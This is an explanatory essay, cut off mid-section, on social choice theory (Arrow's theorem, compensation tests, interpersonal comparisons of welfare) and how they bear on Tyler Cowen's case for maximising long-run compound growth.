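# Using compound growth rates to compare the welfare of societies and generations

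## Why is it hard to say that one social outcome is better than another?

Social choice theory studies how a group can rank its options when its members disagree. It draws on the mathematics of voting and on welfare economics, which studies whether a change leaves a society better or worse off. Comparisons between rich and poor countries, or between present and later generations, raise the same problem, because in almost all of them some people would do better under one outcome and others under the other. Economists often make these comparisons using growth rates. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a society with a lasting lead in growth ends up better for nearly everyone, so nobody need weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, economists worked out most of the logic of why such weighing is difficult.

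### Outcomes, preferences and the Pareto principle

A social outcome is a full description of how things turn out for everyone, including what each person consumes, what work they do, and what freedoms they have. A person's preference ordering ranks all the outcomes under discussion from best to worst, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning the person can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that if they rank x above y and y above z, they also rank x above z. A social welfare ordering is a complete and transitive ranking for society as a whole. A social welfare function expresses such a ranking as numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

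The least controversial way to start ranking social outcomes is the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought the principle debatable only "on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who both want to fight a duel, each because he overrates his own chance of winning. Their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea, but it depends on false beliefs about an uncertain prospect. The principle is harder to reject when people know what they are choosing.

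The weakness of the Pareto criterion is that it leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked. Under this criterion, a reform that doubled the incomes of a million people and cost one person a dollar would be neither better nor worse than no reform, because a million people gain and one loses. Ranking outcomes when some people gain and others lose is called the aggregation problem, and real policies nearly always raise it.

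### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting is the obvious method to try next. Suppose three people must choose among three ways of dividing £100, and each cares only about their own share.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division A | £60 | £0 | £40 |
| Division B | £40 | £60 | £0 |
| Division C | £0 | £40 | £60 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. A should then beat C, but persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so two of the group's three members will vote to replace whichever division it adopts. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered such cycles in 1785. They show that majority voting can produce an intransitive ranking even when each person's own ranking is transitive.

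The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it. Tax rates may work this way, with libertarians near one end and socialists near the other. In that case, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Dividing a sum of money does not work this way, so cycles can arise, and any comparison between two societies has to deal with distribution.

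Arrow asked in 1951 whether some rule other than majority voting would do better. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he wrote down conditions that any acceptable rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking might have to meet. In their modern form there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of preference orderings that people might hold.
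- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x against y depends only on how people rank x against y, and not on where they place some third option z.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever everybody else wants.

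Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

The clash arises because a group that gets its way on one pair of options must get its way on every pair. A group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever every member does, whatever outsiders think. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Suppose only that society ranks x above y when everyone in a group G prefers x and everyone else prefers y. Now suppose that G's members rank x first, y second and z third, while everyone else ranks y first and orders x and z in any way. Society ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by weak Pareto, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. This holds however outsiders order x and z, and by independence it cannot depend on anyone's views about y. G is therefore decisive on x against z, and repeating the argument shows that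 it is decisive on every pair.

The second half of the argument shows that any decisive group of more than one person contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the group is divided into two parts and people have the rankings from the money example. The first part ranks A, then B, then C; the second part ranks B, C, A; everyone outside the group ranks C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so society does too. If society ranks A at least as high as B, it must also rank A above C, which only the first part prefers. If society instead ranks B above A, only the second part agrees. Either way, one part has prevailed alone, and by the earlier argument it is decisive on everything. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive person, a dictator. The process reaches one person only because the population is finite, so an endless line of generations needs separate treatment.

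Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except that it fails to give an ordering for some combinations of preferences, so people often describe Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) points out that this description had lacked a full formal proof, although D'Antoni had proved it for cases where nobody is indifferent between options.

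Most practical voting methods drop the independence condition, which has drawbacks. Under the Borda count with four options, each voter's favourite receives four points, the next three, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with fifteen voters in which option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. If one voter moves the other two options on the ballot but keeps x above z, x beats z by 52 to 51, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and z. This may be tolerable in an election, but it would be strange for the comparison between two societies to depend on people's opinions of a third that nobody is proposing.

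### Could the winners compensate the losers?

A different approach was popular among economists just before Arrow's theorem. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins had persuaded much of the profession that interpersonal comparisons, judgements that one person's welfare or change in welfare is larger than another's, had no scientific meaning. Economists still wanted to recommend reforms that hurt somebody, and in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a way to do it, as *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains. A change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which lowered the price of bread and harmed landowners. Repeal was an improvement if bread buyers gained more than enough to cover the landowners'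 losses. Kaldor considered whether to actually pay the landowners "a political question" outside economics.

If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone is at least as well off as before, so the change is already an improvement by the Pareto principle. If they do not, the losers are worse off, and the fact that they could have been compensated does not help them. Calling the change an improvement in that case means judging that the losses matter less than the gains, which is the sort of judgement the compensation test was meant to avoid.

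In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky also found a fault in the logic. Suppose Adam and Eve live on bread and wine, and each would rather have one loaf and one bottle than two loaves or two bottles. Outcome x has more bread and outcome y has more wine.

| | Adam has | Eve has |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome x | 2 loaves | 1 bottle |
| Outcome y | 1 loaf | 2 bottles |
| y, after Eve gives Adam a bottle | 1 loaf, 1 bottle | 1 bottle |
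| x, after Adam gives Eve a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 1 bottle |

Suppose Adam has two loaves and Eve has one bottle in outcome x, while Adam has one loaf and Eve has two bottles in outcome y. Adam prefers a loaf and a bottle to two loaves, and Eve prefers them to two bottles. After a move from x to y, Eve could give Adam almost all of her extra bottle and both would be better off than in x, so y passes the test against x. After a move from y to x, Adam could give Eve almost all of his extra loaf and both would be better off than in y, so x also passes the test against y, and each outcome counts as an improvement on the other.

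The result arises because the two outcomes contain different mixtures of goods, and each mixture is better suited to some distributions than to others. It does not depend on waste in either starting point. In Scitovsky's diagram, nobody could rearrange the goods within x, or within y, to benefit one person without hurting the other.

Scitovsky proposed a double test, in which the change must pass and the reverse change must fail. The American economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that this still gives too much weight to the existing distribution. He argued for comparing every distribution of welfare that each outcome makes possible. If x would be better for some distributions and y for others, neither is better without qualification. Samuelson would call y an improvement only if, for every way of sharing out x, y could make everyone better off. He applied this standard to national income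 and found that a rise in it, measured at current prices, does not prove that a society's possibilities have improved in this sense.

Reversals matter for comparisons by growth rate because growth changes the mixture of goods. People get more cars and fewer quiet streets, and relative prices shift with the quantities. If there were only one good, or if growth increased every good in the same proportion, reversals could not occur, because the larger total could always be divided to make everyone better off than under the smaller one. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that money measures can mislead even when the totals of all goods stay fixed, since a transfer from one person to another that changes relative prices can produce a positive sum of monetary gains. *The New Palgrave* notes that practical cost-benefit studies usually assume constant relative prices, which removes the problem. *Scitovsky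 Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that critics in law and philosophy have nonetheless used reversals to attack such studies.

Samuelson thought that trying to do without ethical judgements was self-defeating. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) quotes him as saying that working out the conditions for efficiency and then declining to compare people is "like pouring out a glass of water and then refusing to drink".

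### The information a rule may use

Amartya Sen traced Arrow's impossibility result to a shortage of information. A rule in Arrow's framework uses only each person's ranking of the outcomes. It does not use how strongly Adam prefers x to y, or whether Adam is better or worse off than Eve. Arrow excluded this information on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The exclusion also rules out most ideas about equality. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives the example of the doctrine that an extra pound brings less utility to a rich person than to a poor one and that society should maximise total utility. Even this simple doctrine cannot be expressed using rankings alone.

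Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) replaced the rankings with numbers, so that u(x, i) stands for the welfare of person i in outcome x. People can read too much into numbers. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Sen therefore specified which changes to the numbers preserve each kind of information, and required that the social ranking stay the same under all of them. The table gives the main cases. In it, φ is any increasing function, α is any number and β is any positive number. A subscript i means that the function or number may differ from person to person.

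| What one can know | Changes to the numbers that make no difference | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | φᵢ(u) | Dictatorship |
| The relative sizes of a person's own gains | αᵢ + βᵢu | Dictatorship |
| Who is better off than whom | φ(u) | Judging by one position, such as the worst off |
| Who gains more than whom | αᵢ + βu | Adding welfare up |
| Both of these | α + βu | Adding up, judging by the worst off, and some compromises |
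| Both, with a fixed zero of welfare | βu | Also, extra weight for low levels of welfare |

The second row reflects Sen's proof that measuring each person's gains on a private scale does not avoid Arrow's theorem. Independence requires that two outcomes be ranked using only information about those two, and a single gain on a private scale can be made any size by changing the units. A third outcome would provide something to measure the gain against, but independence rules out using one. Avoiding the theorem therefore requires either comparisons between people or dropping a condition. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information the most promising way out. Baccelli (2023), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, defends the claim that comparisons are necessary, though only in a revised form.

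d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out what different comparisons permit. They kept Arrow's unrestricted domain and independence, used the full Pareto principle, and added anonymity: if people swap welfare levels, the outcome is exactly as good as before. Anonymity by itself dissolves the cycle over the £100. If equal sums of money bring the three people equal welfare, then the divisions A, B and C are the same list of welfare levels under different names, and they are equally good.

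Suppose next that people's gains in welfare can be compared but their levels cannot. Let outcome x give two people welfare of 10 and 2, and let outcome y give them 7 and 5. Levels cannot be compared, so subtracting 7 from both of the first person's numbers and 2 from both of the second person's changes nothing of substance. The outcomes become (3, 0) and (0, 3), which differ only by a swap, so by anonymity they are equally good. Therefore x and y, which both total 12, are also equally good. The same reasoning works for any two outcomes with equal totals, and the Pareto principle then ranks larger totals above smaller ones. The only rule left is to add welfare up, as utilitarians do. The ranking does not depend on who has the welfare, which d'Aspremont and Gevers trace to the information assumed. The rule may still favour equal incomes if an extra pound adds less to a rich person's welfare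 than to a poor person's.

Suppose instead that only levels are comparable, and take the outcomes (2, 10) and (3, 4). The better-off person has 6 units more in the first outcome, but any stretching of the common scale that keeps the numbers in order is allowed, and it can turn those 6 units into 6,000 or into a tenth of one. The sizes of gains and losses therefore have no meaning, and no rule can weigh one person's loss against another's gain. A rule can only pick a position, such as the worst off or the middle, and judge by that. d'Aspremont and Gevers add two mild requirements: people whom a choice does not affect should not influence it, and the rule should not be the one that always sides with the best off. Only leximin remains, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst off and, if that is equal, by the next worst off, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls defended a principle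 of this kind, though with goods such as income and liberties in place of welfare. Leximin puts a tiny gain for the worst off ahead of any gain, however large, for any number of people above them.

Kevin Roberts, an Oxford economist who proved several of the central theorems in 1980, thinks a rule for ranking social outcomes needs more than comparisons of welfare levels and gains. His *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) gives a two-person example. Suppose someone judges (10, 10) to be exactly as good as (8, 14) because the higher total makes up for the inequality. Doubling every difference from 10 turns (8, 14) into (6, 18), and halving them gives (9, 12). Neither change alters any comparison of levels or gains, so a rule that uses only those comparisons must judge both to be exactly as good as (10, 10). A person's attitude to slight inequality then fixes their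 attitude to extreme inequality, and nobody can consistently become more averse to inequality as it widens. Such a rule also cannot distinguish a society where everybody is destitute from one where everybody is rich, since adding the same amount to all the numbers changes no comparison. Anyone who thinks that a given gain in welfare matters more in a society where all are badly off therefore also needs a fixed zero point.

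Some of the necessary comparisons are harder than others. One may know that Adam gains more from a change than Eve loses, and more than Abel loses, but not whether he gains more than the two of them lose together. Roberts proved that if one can only rank gains by size, and considers no outcomes besides the two being compared, then the only possible rule is to add up the welfare of two people and ignore everyone else.

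There is also no agreed way to measure welfare so that it can be compared between people. One old idea was to count how many steps of preference each person can distinguish between two options. d'Aspremont repeats an objection to it from Luce and Raiffa. Suppose one voter sorts a hundred candidates into acceptable and unacceptable and sees no other differences, while a second voter ranks all hundred, with 99 steps from first to last. Counting steps gives the second voter 99 times as much weight, though there is no reason to think that voter cares more. d'Aspremont and Gevers concede that the formal theory cannot settle such matters. Before anyone can apply it, somebody must decide how quickly extra income loses its value, and fully rational people may disagree about that.

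The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's utilities by starting from how they rank risky prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with arguing for a step that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent when everyone is. Suppose two prospects depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Adam 1 and Eve 0, and tails gives Adam 0 and Eve 1. In the second, heads gives both of them 1 and tails gives both 0. Each person has an even chance of 1 either way, so both are indifferent, and society must be too, even though the first prospect guarantees inequality and the second guarantees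 equality. Applied to all prospects, the assumptions imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) describes two replies from people who want priority for the worst off. Some, following Peter Diamond, relax the demand that society follow expected utility; others, following Peter Hammond and John Broome, let society override unanimous preferences over risks. A more basic objection, associated with Sen, concerns what the theorem adds up. Its utilities represent each person's choices among gambles, and multiplying Adam's by ten would describe his choices equally well, so the theorem does not fix the weights. Giving Adam and Eve equal weight requires knowing how a unit on Adam's scale compares with a unit on Eve's, and believing that these units measure welfare as well as attitudes to risk. Harsanyi's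 argument makes a strong case for using a weighted sum, but it does not supply these comparisons between people.

Rough comparisons may nevertheless be enough. Sen gave the example of the Emperor Nero, whose pleasure in the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans, whatever the exact scale. He developed this into a theory of partial comparability, in which one outcome ranks above another only if it is better on every scale we cannot rule out. Suppose one unit of Adam's welfare could equal anywhere from a third of a unit to three units of Eve's. If Adam gains 10 units and Eve loses 2, Adam's gain is larger even at the lowest rate, where it equals 3⅓ of Eve's units. If Eve loses 5, the comparison is undecided. The larger the gains are relative to the losses, the less precise the exchange rate needs to be.

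### The notation for growth paths

Compounding is the usual reason for expecting very large gains. A growth path is the sequence of consumption or welfare levels that a society passes through over time. Let c(t) be a society's average consumption per person in year t. If it grows at a constant yearly rate g, compounded continuously, then

c(t) = c(0)e^(gt),

where e is about 2.718 and a rate of 2 per cent a year means g = 0.02. Take two societies that begin with the same consumption and grow at the rates g₁ and g₂. The growth gap, Δg, is the difference g₁ − g₂. When one path is divided by the other the starting levels cancel, which leaves

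c₁(t)/c₂(t) = e^(Δg·t).

If two societies start with the same consumption, the ratio of their later consumption depends only on the gap between their growth rates and the time elapsed. Growth of 3 per cent against 2 therefore produces the same ratio as 1 per cent against none. With a gap of one percentage point, the faster-growing society consumes twice as much as the slower after about 70 years, 2.7 times as much after 100, 7.4 times after 200 and about 148 times after 500.

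If the societies start at different levels, the ratio of the starting levels multiplies the whole expression. A society that begins 20 per cent poorer and grows one percentage point a year faster catches up after about 22 years. Economists distinguish between a level effect, which raises a path once by a fixed proportion, and a growth effect, which changes g permanently. A level effect of 20 per cent is still 20 per cent after a century, while the proportional gain from a higher g keeps growing.

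Consumption c(t) is an average, and each person i has their own path, cᵢ(t), with its own starting point and growth rate. Average consumption can double in 70 years while some people's consumption falls throughout.

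## How is compound growth supposed to settle the matter?

Weighing one society against another is usually hard, but Cowen, in *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay summarising his book, picks out some comparisons that few people find difficult. He thinks it is much better to live in the United States than in Albania, in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, and in Denmark today than in Denmark in 1930. In each pair the much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone, so there are hardly any losses to weigh. Cowen then works backwards. If the much wealthier society is better, people can endorse the choices that lead to it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

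1. Life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone.
2. A small growth gap that lasts long enough makes one society much wealthier than another.
3. Welfare does not count for less because it comes later.
4. A lasting change in the growth rate therefore matters more than the gains and losses it causes along the way.
5. People have some rights that are absolute, or nearly so, and nobody may violate them to raise growth.
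6. A society should therefore maximise its rate of sustainable growth, within the limits that rights set.

The argument needs the step about later welfare because some people lose early. A worker who loses a job to a reform this year gets nothing from the wealth that the reform creates a century later. The later gains can outweigh the worker's loss only if they keep their full weight, because discounting would shrink them almost to nothing. According to a review of the book in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year one life today would count for as much as 39 billion lives 500 years from now.

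Cowen was more exact about what "much wealthier" means in a 2018 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, for Conversations with Tyler. He called it an obvious moral fact that one society is better than another if its standard of living is "three to five times higher". If two societies start out equal and their growth rates differ by Δg, the ratio between their living standards after t years is e^(Δg·t), so setting this to three or five gives the time they take to move that far apart.

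| Growth gap | Years until one is 3 times as rich | Years until one is 5 times as rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 220 | 320 |
| 1 percentage point | 110 | 160 |
| 2 percentage points | 55 | 80 |

These are times for averages. Particular people may gain much sooner or much later.

### What is supposed to grow

Cowen compares a growing economy to the Crusonia plant, an imaginary plant he took from the Chicago economist Frank Knight. It grows larger every season from its own seeds and never stops. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth* traces the name to trees in *Robinson Crusoe*. For anyone who does not discount the future heavily, the plant would be enormously valuable, and harming it would be a very serious mistake.

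The size of the mistake depends on the kind of harm. Cutting off a tenth of the plant once is a level effect, while damaging its roots so that it permanently grows more slowly is a growth effect, which does far more harm in the end. In the interview, Wiblin observed that shocks to a country's GDP often seem to be permanent, and Cowen explained that most new ideas do not disappear and later people build on them. But a shock that permanently lowers GDP without slowing its growth is like the single cut. The argument from compounding depends on lasting changes to the growth rate, and Cowen's greatest worry about the book is that progress may revert to its old course.

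Cowen wants to maximise Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, household production such as cooking and childcare, and environmental amenities to GDP as economists now measure it. The growth must also be sustainable, which for him includes whatever a durable civilisation requires. The Cato Institute's reviewer would prefer the name "Income Plus", since wealth is a stock and GDP is a flow. A country could raise its GDP by working everyone to exhaustion, but Wealth Plus would count the lost leisure against that gain. Historically, GDP and leisure have often risen together. The reviewer notes that the typical employee in a developed country now spends little more than half as much time working outside the home as in 1870.

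The concept of Wealth Plus still doesn't explain why more of it is good. A utilitarian would say that it increases total welfare, but an extra pound seems to do less for people who are already comfortable, and Cowen concedes that utilitarians have only "good but still modest reasons" to want wealth beyond that point. He describes himself as a pluralist, someone who thinks several things are good in themselves. He argues that richer societies produce more creative work and let more people enjoy it, have kinder and more tolerant workplaces, and give people more chances to discover things. He also thinks truth, beauty and justice can matter beyond anyone's preference for them. When Wiblin suggested that harmless drugs might one day make life ten times better, Cowen replied that for a pluralist such a life might be no better, because it would contain more pleasure and less of everything else.

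Comment's *The Elusive Common Good* explains how Cowen can accept plural values without immediately bringing back the aggregation problem. He thinks these values move together, so growth promotes most of them at once. This claim about how societies develop could be false for some values. Cowen says his book gives little guidance on weighing human gains against harm to animals, including suffering in factory farms, and that other philosophers have not solved the problem either.

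The philosopher Agnes Callard, replying to Cowen, argues that the pluralism contributes little to the argument. In her view the real premise is utilitarianism without discounting, which gives future people far more weight in total than people alive now. She says the argument starts with rights, common-sense morality and plural values and leaves them unchanged. Hanson (2018), in a review also titled *Stubborn Attachments*, likewise reduces the book to two main claims: people should care much more about the distant future, and promoting long-run growth is a robust way to help it.

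Callard is largely right about how Cowen deals with people who lose early. When Wiblin suggested that Cowen would sum up the consequences for different people, Cowen agreed, "Subject to rights constraints." Summing is one way of solving the aggregation problem, so the claim that growth avoids the problem holds only when comparing the two societies after they have moved far apart. Before then, Cowen is adding up gains and losses as a utilitarian would.

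The pluralism is useful, though, for comparing rich societies with still richer ones. Joshua Kim, a sociologist who also replied to Cowen, pointed out that even growth below 2 per cent a year would raise American GDP per person from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. Kim asked why, if our grandchildren will be much richer than us anyway, we should choose policies that make them richer still when we could spread today's wealth more evenly. Comparing Denmark with Burkina Faso doesn't help answer this, because Burkina Faso is poor. Someone who cares only about welfare, and thinks that money adds less and less to it, can give only a weak answer, but someone who also values discovery and art has a stronger one, provided that these keep increasing with wealth. Cowen instead replied that good spending on education also raises growth, so growth and equality conflict less than Kim supposed.

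### The limits that rights set

Cowen calls the rights in his theory "absolute" in the essay, and "nearly absolute" and "semi-absolute" in the book. They work as constraints, so one rules out any option that violates them, without weighing the violation against the extra growth it would bring, and maximises growth among the rest. The Cato Institute's reviewer discusses an example from the book in which Cowen would refuse to kill a baby to gain $5 billion of GDP, enough to give 25,000 poor families a new house worth $200,000 each.

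He has two reasons. First, he told Wiblin that some acts are so horrible that it would be hard to go on talking with a person who failed to see it. Second, nobody knows what the baby would have grown up to do, or what losing $5 billion would change in the long run, so nobody can be sure that respecting rights makes the distant future worse. This second reason is a little awkward for the rest of the theory, since the long-run effects of most policies are just as uncertain. Cowen answers that a benefit must be very large to stand out above the "froth" of unpredictable effects. He thinks a lasting rise in growth is large enough, but a small policy's small effect on growth may not be.

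Cowen does not list the rights. He calls them a placeholder and leaves open whether people have a right to be helped as well as a right not to be attacked. The answer affects how many people a reform may leave worse off. If rights protect people only from violence, a reform that leaves a family destitute violates nobody's rights, but if they include a right to subsistence, the reform must come with support for the family.

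### Checking the illustrations

Cowen gives three examples of compounding. The most abstract is that two extra percentage points of annual growth make income three times as high after 55.5 years as it would otherwise be. This is correct, since 1.02^55.5 is almost exactly 3, and continuous compounding gives e^1.11, or 3.03.

Cowen also writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended with Mexico's standard of living. Over 120 years, that difference compounds to a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, so Americans in 1990 would have had about 30 per cent of their actual income. The example is accurate if income per person in Mexico that year was about 30 per cent of the American level, but Cowen gives no income figures for either country.

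He also gives none for South Korea, which he describes as no richer in the early 1960s than much of sub-Saharan Africa. Compounding can easily produce a difference as large as the later one, since a country that grows five percentage points a year faster than another for 55 years ends up about 16 times as rich. South Korea shows that this can happen within a lifetime, but a few decades of fast growth from a poor starting point are weak evidence that a rich country can keep growing faster than others for centuries.

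In the interview Cowen went further and imagined that our ancestors had accepted growth one percentage point lower for the last thousand years. He said we would all be in extreme poverty, with a life expectancy of perhaps 40. But a one-point gap over a thousand years divides income by e^10, or about 22,000, which would turn $60,000 a year into less than $3 a year, too little for anyone to live on. Living standards barely rose for most of that period, so growth a full point lower would have meant centuries of shrinking income, which people already near subsistence could not have survived. Formulas with a constant growth gap work well over a century or two, but over a thousand years they can describe societies that could not exist.

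### Hicks's hope and Polinsky's condition

Cowen's argument has a forerunner in the compensation tests of the 1930s. Hicks knew that a change could pass his test and still leave some people worse off. But in 1941 he wrote that if a society kept making such improvements, there was "a strong probability that almost all" of its members "would be better off" after enough time than if it had followed some other principle. He called this the creed of classical economics and admitted that it might require more patience than people have. The economist W. M. Corden later named it Hicksian optimism.

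In 1972 A. Mitchell Polinsky gave the idea a more exact form, which the economist DeMartino quotes in *Harming Irreparably*. If luck effectively decides who wins and who loses from each change, a long series of changes can give each person an expected gain and almost no chance of an overall loss. Suppose every reform gives £100 to 60 per cent of people and takes £100 from the other 40 per cent, with the losers chosen at random each time. After one reform, 40 per cent of people are worse off, but this falls to about 17 per cent after ten reforms and fewer than 2 per cent after a hundred, when the average person has gained £2,000. Because nearly everyone comes out ahead, nobody has to compare one person's welfare with another's.

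The result depends on different people losing each time. If the same 40 per cent always lose, each of them is £10,000 poorer after a hundred reforms. Polinsky also assumed that no loss, or run of losses, is large enough to ruin a person and end their participation. DeMartino thinks real economic policy meets neither condition, because harm often falls on the most vulnerable and some of it is severe. He adds that money cannot compensate for some harms, such as death or the loss of a community or a valued way of life. His objection is serious for Polinsky's version, in which the losers themselves are supposed to end up better off.

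Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes at length, defends a similar idea by asking which of two societies one would choose to be born into. One forbids every innovation that harms anybody and stays at $3 a day. The other allows innovation, perhaps with a safety net like Norway's, and reaches $137 a day. Almost anyone would choose the second. But a person choosing where to be born is choosing a chance of being a winner, and a blacksmith whose trade disappears has already been born and can't make that choice.

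Even if losses are not random, one might hope that enough technical progress would eventually lift everybody. Xu and Yoshihara (2025), in *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?*, tested this in a simple model. Each generation is one person, who works when young and lives on savings when old, and technology improves over time until it settles at a final level. They then asked for a rule for sharing out goods that meets three conditions:

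- The rule wastes nothing, in the sense that no rearrangement affecting finitely many generations could help someone without hurting anyone.
- Nobody does worse by taking part in the economy than by living alone on their own savings or labour.
- When technology has reached its final level, the young and the old are at least as well off as the young and the old were at the beginning.

Xu and Yoshihara proved that no rule meets all three conditions. Competitive markets meet the first two, so they fail the third. Growth can change the mixture of goods, as it did in Scitovsky's reversals. In the economy used for the proof, output of one good rises while output of the other hardly changes, and the young and the old want the two in different proportions. Several futures can follow from the same starting point, and a rule that works for one may leave somebody worse off in another. If only one future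 were possible, a rule could share out goods so that nobody ever fell behind. Xu and Yoshihara suggest combining markets with redistribution, which is possible because the economy is larger, although some people might then do worse than they would alone.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but Hicks claimed only a strong probability. The theorem also doesn't undermine Cowen's central comparison, since he has in mind societies that have several times as much of nearly everything. His difficulty is that a gap this large takes a long time to develop. If a society grows one percentage point faster than its rival, it needs 110 years to become three times as rich, so the people who benefit most are mostly not the people who lost. In Polinsky's argument, the same person is compensated over a lifetime, whereas in Cowen's the compensation goes to somebody else, who perhaps would not have existed otherwise.

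### Does the argument escape Arrow's theorem?

Cowen presents the book partly as an answer to the scepticism that Arrow's theorem encouraged among economists. The Cato Institute's reviewer replies that the same problem arises within Wealth Plus, because somebody has to decide how much leisure, clean air and consumption each count towards the total. The reviewer thinks Cowen assumes that everybody will agree on these weights, and objects that such agreement "is precisely what appears to be impossible".

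The objection has some force. Suppose three people must choose among a path with more consumption, a path with more leisure and a path with cleaner air, and their rankings form a Condorcet cycle. Whichever path the weights rank first, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. Choosing the weights means choosing a social ranking, and calling the result a measure of wealth does not make it less controversial.

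Arrow proved that no rule can meet his conditions for every combination of preferences people might have, which does not mean that people can never agree. If everybody prefers one path to another, the Pareto principle ranks that pair without any weights. The best reply on Cowen's behalf is that he needs agreement only about very large differences, where people with very different weights reach the same answer.

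Let a simple index of welfare be W = C^(1−a)E^a, where C is consumption, E is environmental amenities and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a person gives to the environment. Suppose a faster-growing society has 20 per cent fewer amenities than its rival. If its consumption is only 5 per cent higher, W is higher only for people whose a is below 0.18. If its consumption is three times as high, W is higher for everyone whose a is below 0.83, so few people are likely to dispute that it is better off, even if they disagree about the right value of a.

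This depends on the loss staying at 20 per cent. If consumption pulls ahead by one percentage point a year while amenities fall behind by half a point a year, W is higher only for people whose a is below two-thirds, and that threshold is the same after 500 years as after five. Compounding enlarges the losses as well as the gains, so disagreement never narrows. The argument therefore relies heavily on Cowen's insistence on sustainable growth and his belief that good things move together.

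He cites people's choices about where to migrate as evidence that they agree about large differences. Migration is good evidence that many people prefer rich societies, but migrants choose a whole society, including its laws and freedoms, and Denmark differs from Burkina Faso in much more than income. People who would do badly in a rich society may also stay at home. The reviewer makes the related point that people in wealthy societies may be better off partly because the state interferes with them less.

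Cowen can also avoid Arrow's theorem without relying on agreement, because he believes that some things are objectively good and the theorem concerns only rankings built from individual preferences. But this would impose his ranking on people who reject his list of good things, and the argument would no longer persuade them by appealing to a comparison they already accept.

If the reply from large differences succeeds, it produces a ranking with gaps. It puts Denmark above Burkina Faso but does not rank two societies whose incomes differ by 5 per cent. Arrow required a complete ranking, so his theorem does not rule out one like this, just as it does not rule out the Pareto criterion. But the instruction to "maximise the growth rate" has no gaps, and ranks even 2.1 per cent above 2 per cent. If two societies start with equal incomes and grow at those rates, one takes about 1,100 years to become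 three times as rich as the other. Until then, people can reasonably disagree about which is better unless they also accept Cowen's way of adding up gains and losses. A reform that raises income by 5 per cent once, and leaves the growth rate alone, never produces a large difference, so somebody still has to judge it by comparing what the winners gain with what the losers lose.

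## When does faster growth leave nearly everyone better off?

Cowen claims that life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone, but this does not specify when faster growth makes people better off than they would otherwise have been. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he agreed that hardly any policies make virtually everyone better off, but said that faster growth makes people "as a whole" much better off over a few generations. The time this takes depends on the difference in growth rates, and on whether "everyone" means each person or each position from poorest to richest.

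### Every person or every position

Rank dominance compares outcomes by income position, whereas the Pareto principle compares them person by person. When the people in each outcome are ordered from poorest to richest, one outcome rank-dominates the other if income is at least as high at every position and higher at some position. Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, gives an example with two people. In outcome x the first person has 5 and the second has 3, while in outcome y the first has 2 and the second has 4. The higher income is 5 in x and 4 in y, and the lower income is 3 in x and 2 in y, so x rank-dominates y. But x is not better by the Pareto principle, because the second person has less in x than in y.

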